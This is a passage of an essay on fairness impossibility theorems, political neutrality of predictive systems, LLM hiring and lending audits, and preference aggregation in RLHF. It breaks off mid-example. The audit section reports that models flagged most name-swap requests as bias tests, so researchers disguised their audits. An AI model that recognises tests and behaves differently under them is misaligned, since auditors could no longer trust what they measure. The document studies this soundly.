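Matsui Smola and Smola measured a different conflict, between equal error rates and equal selection rates. They define a decision rule's predictive signal as the percentage of people with the outcome that the rule flags, minus the percentage of people without the outcome that it flags. The signal is 0 for a useless rule and 100 points for a perfect one. The gap in selection rates plus the largest gap in error rates must be at least the gap in base rates times the signal. Along the frontier set by this minimum, a designer must accept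 more unfairness to keep more signal. The proof that equal error rates and equal selection rates conflict also shows that a rule with exactly equal error rates lies on this frontier.

The table shows the most signal such a rule could keep on three datasets, and the gap in selection rates that follows.

| Dataset and groups | Gap in base rates | Signal with equal error rates | Resulting gap in selection rates |
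|---|---|---|---|
| US incomes, men and women | 19.9 points | 63 points | 12.6 points |
| COMPAS, Black and white defendants | 13.2 points | 31 points | 4.0 points |
| Californian incomes, white and non-white people | 8.6 points | 64 points | 5.5 points |

The four-point loss in the COMPAS case is small mainly because the data predict reoffending so poorly. Better prediction would worsen the conflict between accuracy and equal selection rates, since a perfect rule's selection rates differ by the whole gap in base rates. But it would ease the conflict between calibration and equal error rates, which disappears when prediction is perfect. Whether more accuracy makes a system fairer therefore depends on which criteria are in conflict.

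Equal error rates also have a less visible drawback. On all three datasets, the best rule with equal error rates achieved equality by predicting worse for the group that was easier to predict, while predicting no worse for the other group. Critics of equality in other fields call this levelling down. On COMPAS, the signal for the group that was easier to predict fell from 37 points to 31.

Requiring small gaps in both error rates and selection rates reduces accuracy much more. Suppose two groups of equal size have base rates of 50% and 20%, and a rule must have equal error rates across the groups and selection rates within three percentage points of each other. Matsui Smola and Smola prove a bound that implies this rule will misclassify at least 31.5% of people. Predicting that nobody has the outcome misclassifies 35%.

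A designer could instead replace a criterion with a weaker one, but only some weaker criteria avoid the conflict. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that equal error rates conflict even with a rule that lets each group's average score differ from its base rate, provided the difference is the same for both groups. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) identifies a weakened form of calibration, called Spanning, that does not conflict with equal error rates. Anyone who adopts Spanning has to explain why it still protects what people wanted from calibration. If the criteria are met only approximately, someone likewise has to decide how large a gap is tolerable and which criterion should give way.

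### Asking whether the records can be trusted

Most of the criteria compare predictions with recorded outcomes, and the records may be wrong. In *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness* (2016), Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian separate the qualities a decision maker cares about, such as a person's real tendency to commit crimes, from what she can observe, such as arrests. She has to assume how the two are related. One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the records reflect the underlying quality reasonably well. Another, "we're all equal", is that the groups do not differ in that quality, so any difference in the records comes from how society treats people or records what they do. The first assumption makes it fair to treat people with similar records similarly, whatever selection rates result, while the second makes equal selection rates a natural aim.

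Suppose that 30% of each group would commit a new crime, but the police catch 90% of the offenders in one group and 60% in the other. The recorded base rates are then 27% and 18%. If one person from each group has a 50% chance of offending, their chances of arrest are 45% and 30%, and a score calibrated to arrests will give them those numbers. An auditor with only the arrest records would find no fault with the score.

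This approach turns part of a moral disagreement into a factual one, which evidence can help resolve. Hellman argues that very unequal error ratios are a reason to spend money on better data. She cites Sandra Mayson's proposal to predict only arrests for serious violent crime, which are probably a more reliable measure than arrests in general. Raghavan describes work by Blum and Stangl, who found that if the data are biased in certain ways, requiring equal error rates can make decisions more accurate. In these cases, the apparent loss of accuracy comes from measuring it against the biased data, so fairness and accuracy do not conflict.

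However, nobody can observe the underlying quality directly, so two auditors could look at the same arrest figures and make opposite assumptions about it, and the evidence often can't show who is right. Reliable records would not settle everything either. If children from one group attend worse schools and later reoffend more often as a result, the difference in reoffending is real, but whether a court may hold it against them is still a moral question.

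### Changing the decision or the institution

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Ben Green argues that looking only at individual decisions is too narrow. In Raghavan's account of the proposal, reformers should first identify the inequality that matters, then work out what might remedy it, and only then ask whether an algorithm could help.

Some critics would stop using predictions in bail decisions altogether. Raghavan cites a brief to the Pennsylvania Supreme Court that opposed risk assessment in Philadelphia's bail system, partly because of the impossibility results. Others would keep the predictions but change how courts respond to them. Mayson argues that courts should treat high risk as a sign that someone needs support, not as grounds for blame. A court could arrange transport for a defendant who is likely to miss a hearing instead of jailing them. Error rates would still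 differ between groups, but people flagged by mistake would have much less reason to complain.

That is less true when help is scarce. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two ways for a public agency to share out a limited resource. Strict ranking serves everyone in the most urgent category before moving on to the next, while weighting reserves a fixed share for each category. Moon and Guha prove that as the resource becomes scarcer, strict ranking can make the ratio between two groups' chances of getting help arbitrarily large.

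Suppose that 1,000 people apply for housing, half from each of two groups, and that 90 of the 100 most urgent cases are from the first group. The agency houses the most urgent cases first and fills any remaining places by lottery. With 550 places, 59% of the first group and 51% of the second get housing. With 100 places, the figures are 18% and 2%. If the agency instead reserves only 40 of the 100 places for urgent cases and allocates the other 60 by lottery among less urgent applicants, the figures are about 13% and 7%, but 60 of the most urgent cases are left without a home. The gap between the groups changes with the number of places and the rule for allocating them, even though the predictions of urgency are correct throughout.

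Sometimes changing what the system predicts removes the conflict. The classical theorems concern yes-or-no outcomes, and Elzayn and Goldin show that they need not hold for quantities. In their example, the outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the system's only information is which half of the range each person falls in. It therefore gives everyone a score of 0.25 or 0.75. Most people in the lower half belong to one group and most in the upper half to the other, but within each half, group membership is unrelated to the exact outcome. The scores are then calibrated in both groups, and people with the same outcome get the same score, even though prediction is imperfect and the groups' averages differ. Real data will rarely meet these conditions.

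A system can also pass some cases to a human. Raghavan notes that it could then satisfy every criterion on the cases it keeps, for instance by keeping a set in which both groups have the same base rate. The theorems still apply to all the decisions taken together, so this passes the conflict to the human without removing it.

Green's approach still involves contested values, and he accepts that people disagree politically about which social hierarchies to reform. A related proposal by Davis and colleagues, which Raghavan also describes, would have a hiring system score women, trans and non-binary applicants higher to make up for past exclusion. People who think employers should ignore gender will object to this at least as strongly as to any statistical criterion. Green's approach can also be hard to carry out, because a company that sells risk scores usually has no power to reform the bail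 system.

### Matching the criterion to the cost of each error

A designer can also start from the harm that each kind of mistake does. Suppose a person's risk of having the outcome is r, a false positive costs C₊, and a false negative costs C₋. Flagging the person has an expected cost of (1 − r)C₊, and not flagging them has an expected cost of rC₋. Flagging is therefore the better choice when

**r > C₊ / (C₊ + C₋)**

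William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century jurist, thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a court applied that ratio to bail, it would jail only defendants whose risk was above 10/11, or about 91%. In medical screening, missing a disease is usually worse than raising a false alarm. If missing a cancer is 50 times as bad as ordering an unnecessary scan, doctors should follow up whenever the risk is above 1/51, or about 2%. Hellman describes a doctor who recommended rabies shots for a baby after a bat got into the house. A bite was unlikely, and few bats have rabies, but the disease is fatal without prompt treatment.

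The harm from each kind of error also indicates which error rate matters most. In medical screening, a positive result normally leads to another test, so patients whose illness is missed have the most to lose, and an auditor should compare false negative rates. In bail decisions, a flag can put a harmless person in jail, so the false positive rate matters more.

The same figures can then be acceptable in one setting and not in the other. In the version of the two-group example with equal predictive values and false negative rates, the system wrongly flags harmless people four times as often in group A. If it screens for cancer, patients with the disease have the same chance of detection in both groups, but group A gets more unnecessary scans. If it sets bail, the extra flags put harmless defendants in jail. A court that decides these false positives matter most can give up equal false negative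 rates. It can then equalise the false positive rates and keep the predictive values equal, but only by missing most of group A's future offenders.

Giving each type of error the same weight for everyone does not make error rates equal across groups. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that a rule minimising expected loss satisfies a form of group calibration if the weights are the same for every group. The rule does not satisfy it if the weights differ and some people's risks lie between the resulting thresholds. To equalise false positive rates, a court would normally have to jail people in one group at a lower level of risk than people in the other, as if jailing a harmless person mattered less in that group. Hellman herself says that convicting Black defendants on weaker evidence than white ones would plainly be unequal treatment.

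She would prefer to make predictions more accurate, if necessary by letting the system use race to decide which other facts to count. Unstable housing, for instance, might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black ones. Greater accuracy would reduce the total in Elzayn and Goldin's equation, so this remedy avoids some of the conflict without choosing between the criteria, but only to the extent that better information exists.

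Comparing harms also requires deciding whose harms to include, which is a separate question from who has the authority to decide how much each harm counts. The legal scholar Aziz Huq would include crime victims, who often belong to the same racial group as the offender, and would ask whether a system does a minority group more good than harm overall. Hellman compares only the people the system scores, and she thinks a benefit to others in their group does not make up for treating them unfairly. A bail system that jailed many harmless Black defendants but prevented even more crimes against Black victims could pass Huq's test and still be unfair in Hellman's view.

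## Judging whether an unavoidable choice rules out neutrality

Chouldechova's equation applies to light bulbs as well as defendants. Suppose a shop buys bulbs from two factories, and 20% of one factory's bulbs are faulty but only 5% of the other's. If the shop's testing machine has the same predictive value and the same false negative rate for both factories, it must reject good bulbs from the first at almost five times the rate it rejects good bulbs from the second. The shop could adjust the machine to make these rates equal, but then the predictive value or the false negative rate would differ between the factories. The shop therefore has to choose which measures to equalize, but nobody would accuse it of taking sides in a moral or political dispute.

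The theorems are about counts and averages and contain no claims about values. Even if the designer must choose, concluding that the system is not neutral requires a further premise about what the choice is based on. People have argued for such a premise on three grounds: a system's aims can leave its output undetermined, wrong conclusions can do harm, and it is difficult to avoid taking a side in a political dispute.

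### Aims that leave the answer open

Phillips-Brown starts with search engines, which people usually take to aim at relevance. Suppose someone searches for "hurricane". One page explains in detail how hurricanes form, then discusses forest fires and Hurricane Hortense. Another explains only briefly how hurricanes form, then discusses tornadoes and Hurricane Katrina. The first page has more information about hurricanes in general, but the second is more relevant in other respects, because people talk about Katrina far more than Hortense and tornadoes resemble hurricanes more than forest fires do.

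To rank the pages, the engine has to weigh these respects against each other, and Phillips-Brown argues that the concept of relevance does not determine the weights. Similarly, if Jack is quicker-witted than Nashid but worse at mathematics, there may be no fact about which of them is more intelligent overall. When relevance does not settle the ranking, some other value has to, so the engine is not neutral relative to its aim.

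One objection is that the searcher's purpose determines the weights. A priest once asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton answered that banks were where the money was. Someone who searches for "Why did Sutton rob banks?" may share the priest's interest and need pages about Sutton's character and motives, or may think like Sutton and need pages about the takings and the risk of prison. Which pages are relevant depends on the purpose, and perhaps a full enough description of the purpose would always determine a ranking.

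Phillips-Brown accepts that some purposes do this. But a child who is simply curious about hurricanes has no particular aspect in mind, and the engine still has to put some page first. This reply shows that a search engine cannot be neutral for every search, but the engine might still be neutral when the purpose is definite, such as finding a particular company's home page.

The same problem arises for a pretrial risk score that combines the risk of a new crime with the risk of missing a court date. If one defendant is slightly more likely to reoffend and another is slightly more likely to miss court, their order depends on which risk is measured. Fairness may also have several dimensions that can conflict. If so, a vendor aiming for "a fair score" could not appeal to fairness to decide between equal predictive values and equal error rates. However, Hedden and Hellman disagree about whether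 fairness has this structure. If Hedden is right that fairness does not require equal error rates, there is nothing to weigh against calibration. The argument also assumes that things with several dimensions sometimes cannot be compared overall, which some philosophers deny.

Even where an aim leaves a choice open, a contested moral value need not settle it. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, examines an early neural network that read handwritten digits. To improve accuracy, its designers built in the factual assumption that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting elsewhere. They also had to choose how to measure the network's errors during training. They used the mean squared error because their training method could not work with a simple count of right and wrong answers. The evidence did not force this choice, but they made it for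 engineering convenience, and no political view depends on it. Sterkenburg concludes that some arguments move too quickly from gaps in the evidence to values, although he agrees that designers cannot avoid some choices that go beyond the pursuit of truth. He also admits that he looks mainly at the learning algorithm, and that social values may enter more clearly when someone decides what problem the system should solve.

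A choice made for a mundane reason can still have results that people dispute. To adapt one of Phillips-Brown's examples, suppose that ranking pages mainly by popularity takes less computing power, and that Black-run businesses tend to be less popular than white-run ones. An operator who ranks by popularity to save money will push Black-run businesses down the page. The operator's reason has nothing to do with race, but people could reasonably object to the ranking.

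Phillips-Brown also distinguishes two things an external value can do. It can override the aim, as when a search engine buries a highly relevant page about a scandal to protect a politician. Another example is Google ranking its own shopping service above more relevant rivals, for which the European Union fined it €2.42 billion in 2017. Or an external value can complement the aim by settling a question the aim leaves open. Operators can avoid overriding the aim but often can't avoid complementing it, so it makes little sense to object that an external value has complemented the aim, though it can make good sense to object to the particular value. Choosing a fairness criterion for a bail system when the aim doesn't specify one is very different from lowering the scores of the mayor's friends, even though neither system is neutral relative to its aim.

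### The cost of drawing the wrong conclusion

Evidence about future behaviour falls short of proof, so anyone who acts on it risks being wrong. Philosophers call this inductive risk. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that it brings ethics into science itself. We would want much stronger evidence that a drug did not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles had no defects, because a mistake about the drug could kill people. Statisticians face the same question when they choose a significance level. At the 5% level, in Rudner's account, a scientist accepts the risk of being wrong one time in twenty, and no theory establishes that this is the right risk to take. He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and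 whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

Johnson (2024), in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, applies Rudner's argument to machine learning. A program that recognises human shapes may need to be right only 75% of the time if it switches on office lights, but it has to be nearly perfect if it helps a self-driving car avoid pedestrians. In the COMPAS dispute, Johnson thinks that people who give priority to false positives are in effect repeating Rudner's argument. They hold that wrongly flagging Black defendants does so much harm that courts should demand stronger evidence before flagging anyone, or should not make such predictions at all. Defenders of risk assessment also argue from the harm that errors do, since they expect judges without such tools to make more biased decisions.

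Inductive risk connects the theorems to values better than the vagueness of a system's aim does, because any threshold implies a view about how bad each kind of error is. By the formula for weighing errors, a court that jails everyone with a risk above 50% acts as if jailing a harmless defendant and releasing a dangerous one were equally bad. At a threshold of 80%, it acts as if jailing the harmless defendant were four times as bad. The judges may never have thought about this ratio, but their decisions fit some ratios better than others.

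Not every threshold is contested. Most people would agree that sitting in the dark for a moment matters less than being hit by a car, but they disagree a great deal about how many harmless people a court may jail to prevent a violent crime. So for bail, the argument supports the premise that the choice rests on contested values, but for office lighting it hardly does.

Johnson also defends a more ambitious argument, taken from the philosopher Helen Longino, that we cannot cleanly separate the values that lead towards truth from social values. Johnson's example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. Clinical trials had not accounted for average sex differences in metabolism, and two decades later researchers found that women were getting nearly twice as much as they should. Treating men as the standard patient made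 the science simpler, so a preference for simplicity introduced a social bias. But a scientist who cared only about accuracy would also have had reason to reject the single dose, so the example is weak evidence that scientific and social values are inseparable.

### The midpoint and silence

Fisher and colleagues draw on political theory to argue that AI systems cannot be politically neutral. A system that seeks the midpoint between left and right still takes a political position, because moderate views are one. A system that says nothing implicitly favours the stronger side through its inaction. Even holding neutrality as an ideal means favouring values such as tolerance and civility over others. They add that nobody can be sure of having achieved neutrality, because the consequences of an action are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden.

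For the points about the midpoint and inaction they cite Iwasa, whose own argument about the midpoint is narrower. If one citizen wants −4 on a scale of how much of some good the state provides, and another wants 6, Iwasa counts a state that provides 1 as neutral because it is equally far from both. If a third citizen who wants 1 joins the dispute, providing 1 favours her, and no number is equally far from all three. The existence of moderates therefore refutes a claim to be neutral between all political views, but not a claim to be neutral between two named parties.

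The argument about inaction is also less conclusive than it looks. Iwasa, following Raz, describes the father who stays out of his children's quarrel in Montefiore's example as neutral but unfair. On that account, someone can favour the stronger side by doing nothing and still be neutral, and the complaint is about fairness. Iwasa does think that withholding help is sometimes non-neutral, as it may be in the case of Uruguay, Somalia and Ethiopia. The children's quarrel shows that inaction can leave the outcome lopsided, which counts against neutrality only if we judge neutrality by the outcome.

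Uncertainty about whether a system is neutral also does not show that it isn't. A judge may be impartial even if no one can verify the judge's motives. Fisher and colleagues point out that a language model's output is partly random, so a model that is neutral on average could still give a biased answer on a particular occasion. One such answer does not show that the model is biased, just as one toss landing heads does not show that a coin is unfair.

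### The case that neutrality survives

**Leaving the decision to someone else.** Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, used Rudner's argument to reach a different conclusion, that scientists who want to do the most good should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. Whether it should accept that the whole batch is safe depends on what the vaccine is for. The evidence might be good enough for inoculating pet monkeys but too weak for inoculating children. If the laboratory applies the stricter standard to everyone, vets will have to reject vaccine that was safe enough for their purposes. It does better to report the probability that the batch is safe and let the doctor and the vet each decide whether to use it.

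A vendor of risk scores can defend itself in the same way. One judge might use a score to set bail, and another might use it to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble. According to Johnson, Northpointe's guide for practitioners places tools like COMPAS in the first of five stages, assessment, and leaves the later stages, such as interpreting the results and making a plan, to the people handling the case.

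This defence addresses much of the challenge from the impossibility results. Calibration is part of what makes probabilities accurate. If base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, the groups' average scores must then differ among people who have the outcome, among people who don't, or among both. But the vendor does not favour one group or moral theory by reporting the scores. A trade-off between kinds of mistake arises when somebody acts on them.

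Rudner's reply was that reporting a probability means accepting a hypothesis about it. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. He did not think this removed the difficulty, because his view needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence fixes probabilities. He had no such theory, and he counted Rudner's objection among the strongest reasons to doubt that one was available. He also conceded that his view looked nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

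Johnson allows that a computer might come closer than a human scientist to simply recording how strongly the evidence supports each possibility. But somebody still has to decide when a model is reliable enough to sell. Releasing it has consequences, even if merely having a degree of confidence does not, so the right decision depends on what happens to people if the model's probabilities are wrong.

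Johnson also objects that risk scores sway judges, often in ways that widen sentencing disparities for marginalised groups, so the vendor cannot treat the judge's decision as wholly separate. Johnson adds that most machine learning systems in use classify people or things rather than only estimating probabilities. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but repairs it for scientists who advise policy makers, partly by considering the form in which they must report their results. With COMPAS, for example, somebody decided where the "low risk" label ends before any judge saw a score. Jeffrey's defence works best for a vendor who supplies only the probability of a clearly described outcome.

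**Aims that determine the output.** Phillips-Brown's argument works only if a system's aim doesn't fully determine its output, and some aims do. A program that lists names alphabetically needs no other value. A system that aims only to predict new arrests within two years, by an agreed measure of accuracy, comes fairly close to this. Given that aim, requiring equal error rates would introduce an outside value, while leaving the scores alone would not.

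The drawback of judging neutrality relative to an aim is that the moral question moves to the choice of aim. In December 2016, Google's top result for "did the Holocaust happen?" was a neo-Nazi page denying it. Demoting that page for being false departs from neutrality if the search engine's only aim is relevance, but not if it also aims at truth. Phillips-Brown infers that some arguments about bias are really arguments about which aim a system should have. Likewise, a vendor who says its score is neutral relative to predicting arrests and a critic who says courts should not be predicting arrests can both be right.

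**Choosing by lot.** If an aim leaves several options open, a designer could pick one at random. Phillips-Brown replies with the example of a newspaper that can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If it draws one of the six names, each candidate has the same chance, but the interview is twice as likely to go to a Republican as to a Democrat. If it first draws a party and then one of its candidates, the parties have the same chance, but each Democrat is twice as likely to be picked as each Republican. The newspaper therefore has to decide whether to be neutral between candidates or between parties before it can draw lots.

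The conflict arises because the parties have unequal numbers of candidates. With three candidates from each party, one draw would be neutral in both ways, much as equal base rates remove the conflict between fairness criteria. A newspaper that promised only to be neutral between the parties could keep its promise by drawing a party first. So the example shows that a lottery cannot be neutral in every respect, but it can still be neutral in one respect that people have agreed on.

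A rule can have unequal effects even when the reason for it is neutral. Suppose a court sets a high threshold for detention because the law presumes innocence. The rule may jail more harmless people from one group than from another, but the court's reason does not mention either group, and people with very different religions and politics can accept it. The impossibility theorems are about results, so they do not show that this reason is partisan.

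*Neutrality, Political* leaves open whether the principle of neutrality requires neutral reasons or the stricter standard of equal impact, and holds that the answer must reflect the deeper values behind the principle. Someone who objects to the state declaring one way of life superior may be content with neutral reasons, but someone who wants every way of life to have the same chance of success will care about the effects.

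Iwasa takes from the legal scholar Michael Perry the objection that any justification for neutrality must itself side with some view of politics, and that a theocrat or a Stalinist will reject it. That seems correct, but it counts only against a claim to be neutral between all views. A court can claim that its rule is neutral between Catholics and atheists without promising to satisfy people who reject courts of that kind.

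Fisher and colleagues quote Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and conclude that AI developers should approximate it even though they cannot fully achieve it. Iwasa reads Raz as holding that the state cannot even approximate neutrality. The two positions are less opposed than they sound, because the concept of neutrality may allow for degrees even if there is no agreed baseline for measuring them in the cases Raz discusses.

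In Iwasa's numerical example, whether the state becomes more neutral depends on how we measure neutrality. The citizens want −4, 1 and 6, and the state could supposedly become more neutral by providing 1,000, which is useless to all of them. It would then be 1,004, 999 and 994 away from what they want. Those distances are within about 1% of one another, so providing 1,000 is more neutral than providing 1 if we compare ratios. It is less neutral if we compare differences, because the largest and smallest distances differ by 10, compared with 5 if the state provides 1.

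Once people settle on a measure, they can compare systems. A bail system with false positive rates of 10% and 11% for two groups is closer to equality on that measure than one with rates of 10% and 40%. This difference remains even though perfect equality on every criterion is provably impossible. But a claim that one system is "more neutral" must specify the measure, because a change that narrows the gap on one criterion may widen it on another.

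### Which claims the argument defeats

The theorems weaken the case for neutrality in effect the most. If base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect, no useful system can affect the groups equally by every standard people care about. The theorems therefore rule out a developer's claim that a system has equal effects when the developer doesn't say which effects. A specific claim, such as that the false positive rates are equal, can still be true, and an auditor can check it.

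A score can come closer than a decision to being neutral in the scientific sense. A vendor can keep political and financial interests out of its probability estimate, subject to Rudner's point about when an estimate is good enough to use. The threshold for jailing someone, however, depends on values. People may agree on how bad each kind of error is when the decision is about light bulbs, but they disagree when it is about bail.

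The theorems do not rule out neutrality of intention, because a designer can pick a criterion without wanting either group to do better. They do not rule out neutrality of justification either, though they make it harder to claim by default. Once a designer knows that two criteria conflict, "we treated everyone fairly" is not enough to justify choosing one of them. She needs a further reason that the parties to the dispute could accept. She may have one, such as the presumption of innocence, but if the parties reject every available reason, the system lacks neutrality of justification. Sterkenburg borrows a distinction that helps to separate intention from justification, using the example of a politician who votes for better care for the elderly because he owns nursing homes. The vote may have a good public justification even though his motive is self-interested. A designer's motive for choosing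 a criterion can likewise differ from her public justification for it.

Applying one rule to everyone is also compatible with the theorems. A court that uses the same threshold for both groups treats them neutrally, even when error rates differ. Critics may reply that the groups' circumstances are too different for the same rule to be fair. That is a serious objection, but it concerns whether neutral treatment is good enough, and the court could accept it and still maintain that it used one rule.

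Whether a system is neutral relative to its aim depends on how precisely that aim determines its output. A system meant to predict a specified outcome as accurately as possible may be neutral in this sense, but one meant to produce "fair" or "appropriate" bail decisions probably is not, unless someone can show that there is a reason based on fairness itself to prefer one of the conflicting criteria.

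## Applying the results to general-purpose assistants

An employer can give an assistant a job advertisement and fifty résumés and ask which ten applicants to interview. For that task, the assistant is a predictive system. It flags ten people, and each applicant either would or would not do the job well. If the share who would do it well differs between groups, the classical theorems apply as they do to COMPAS, because the theorems don't depend on how a system chooses whom to flag. The same is true of an assistant that scores loan applications or ranks patients by urgency.

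### Audits of hiring and lending

Researchers usually look for bias in such uses by changing only the name on an application. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models pairs of invented applicants for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs in the United States. The two applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, acting as a hiring manager and deciding whether to offer each applicant a phone interview.

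GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from before 2024, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. It gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 pairs, and chose the one with the white name in 953 of them. An earlier field experiment had found a gap of 1.6 points at 108 large American companies. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, although the two smallest gaps are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues count a gap in either direction as a failure of equal treatment.

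Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five current models, covering hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons, though this does not prove there was none. In hiring, the test was sensitive enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as one that an earlier study had reported for charitable aid, but in lending and triage it was not. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places on average, an effect at least comparable to any demographic effect in the rankings.

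The models could also identify obvious tests. When four applications differed only in the names, the models ranked them equal every time, and 89% of the time their responses described the request, unprompted, as a fairness or bias test. The results were much the same when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, so the ties are not evidence that the models take special care about race. Vohra and Ravikiran had to mix applications of varying quality to get informative rankings, so that no single request looked like an audit.

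A result for one prompt may not hold for another. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that the wording of a job advertisement could change the direction of racial bias in models that anyone can download. Inclusive language led some models to favour non-white candidates, while language about cultural fit led some to penalise them. An employer who writes the advertisement and picks the model therefore affects how the system treats applicants, perhaps without knowing it.

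Name-swapping audits test whether a model treats applications the same when only the name differs. They cannot measure calibration or error rates, because the applicants are invented and have no job performance to compare with the model's predictions. They also remove the differences between groups that make fairness criteria conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants from one group hold a required licence, compared with 40 of 100 from another, and the model selects exactly those who hold it. Swapping names would not change its decisions, but the selection rates would still be 60% and 40%. A vendor whose model passes the audit can claim that it treats identical applications equally, but not that its selection rates or error rates are equal across groups.

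### Open-ended text

An assistant that drafts a condolence letter does not classify people and has no error rate, so the classical theorems do not apply to it directly. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless argues that a general-purpose language model cannot be fair by the standards developed for narrow systems, even on a single nontrivial measure. This conclusion is stronger than the classical theorems support.

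One of those standards is that the system should not have access to a person's gender, nationality or other sensitive attributes. A lender can delete these from a spreadsheet, but a language model learns from ordinary text, where they appear throughout. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Alice, who grew up in Portugal and so had an easy time on a trip to South America. If the mention of Portugal is removed, the reader loses the hint that she visited Brazil, where people also speak Portuguese.

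Another standard is that the people who produce content should get fair shares of exposure. A search engine can meet this standard for San Francisco's coffee shops. But if someone asks an assistant how to roast coffee beans, it may take the answer from several websites without sending visitors to any of them, which leaves no exposure to divide.

The results are hard to apply to a general-purpose assistant because its many uses have different requirements. It should perhaps ignore gender when assessing a loan, but a doctor may need it to take sex or pregnancy into account. There is also no obvious population over which to calculate its error rates. Finally, fair components can form an unfair product, for example when a chatbot is combined with an image generator.

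The argument from many uses is the most convincing, and it has some mathematical support. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ between groups, features that contain no information about group membership, either overall or among people with the same outcome, also contain no information about the outcome. A developer therefore cannot remove group information from a model's internal features once and expect every later use to be both fair and accurate.

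The other arguments prove less. A system can know someone's gender and still treat them fairly, so the impossibility of unawareness does not make fairness impossible. The coffee example shows that one measure of fairness to producers is no longer useful, but website owners could still complain that the assistant takes their work without paying, and a new measure could capture that. Anthis and colleagues concede that they did not develop their claims mathematically and that new frameworks may overcome the difficulties. They also recommend testing models in specific contexts. They make a strong case against certifying an assistant as fair for every use, but it does not rule out the narrower claim that an assistant is fair for one particular use.

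Than proves three limits, two of which hold for any non-negative measure of cost, including one for generated text. Suppose the cost is the number of errors in a medical answer. The best possible assistant averages 0.2 errors for patients with a rare disease, because research is thin, and 0.05 for everyone else. If one patient in ten has the rare disease, the lowest possible overall average is 0.065. An assistant with equal averages for both groups cannot get below 0.2, so it would have to give the other patients worse answers than it could. Equality therefore conflicts with quality, but only after someone has decided what counts as an error and how much each one matters.

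### Accuracy and equal agreement

A similar conflict arises with political questions. In a hypothetical case, two sides, L and R, disagree about ten factual claims, and the evidence supports L on seven and R on three. An assistant that reports the evidence accurately agrees with L 70% of the time. To agree with each side on five claims, it would have to misreport the evidence on at least two of the seven where it supports L. Truthfulness and equal agreement therefore conflict even if the assistant judges the evidence perfectly.

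The conflict between calibration and equal selection rates also persists under perfect prediction, and the two cases have the same structure. Each side's ten positions correspond to a group, and agreeing with a position corresponds to selecting it. The base rates of truth are 70% for L and 30% for R, so a perfect assistant selects the two groups at different rates, although its error rate is zero for both. If it misreports two claims to equalise agreement, it rejects two of L's seven true positions and endorses two of R's seven false ones, so all its errors favour R. An assistant that was wrong with the same probability e on every claim would agree with L on 7 − 4e claims on average. That equals five only if e is one half, which is no more accurate than tossing a coin.

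A developer can therefore aim for both accuracy and equal error rates, but not for both accuracy and equal agreement with each side. An assistant may agree with one side more often because the evidence supports that side more often.

The example assumes that the assistant answers all ten questions. If it declined to answer four on which L is right, it would agree with each side three times and misreport nothing, but it would withhold four true answers. The 70% also depends on who chose the ten claims, since another list might favour R. People may also dispute what the evidence supports, in which case they would dispute a developer's claim to be accurate.

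Evidence also cannot settle every disagreement. It can help show whether a tax cut raised employment, but not how much employment matters compared with equality. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes that assistants meet a fixed minimum of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and adapt to people's different values beyond that. The proposal rules out misreporting two claims to please R, but leaves open what an assistant should do when the dispute is about values.

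### Combining raters' preferences

Developers often use human raters to help answer that question. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of an assistant's answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers in a way that predicts the raters' choices, and the developer trains the assistant to produce answers with high scores. When raters disagree, the reward model has to combine their preferences into one score for each answer. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, has examined the problem of combining preferences since the 1950s.

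Its most famous result is Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951, which Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, apply to AI training. Suppose a rule turns several people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. Arrow set these conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
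- The collective ranking is complete and transitive. It compares every pair of options, and if it puts A above B and B above C, it puts A above C.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B, whatever they think of other options.

Arrow proved that the only rules meeting all of these conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail.

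Majority voting is not a dictatorship, so it must break at least one of the other conditions. Suppose three equal-sized groups of raters compare three responses to a question about abortion: a balanced answer, a refusal, and one that takes a side.

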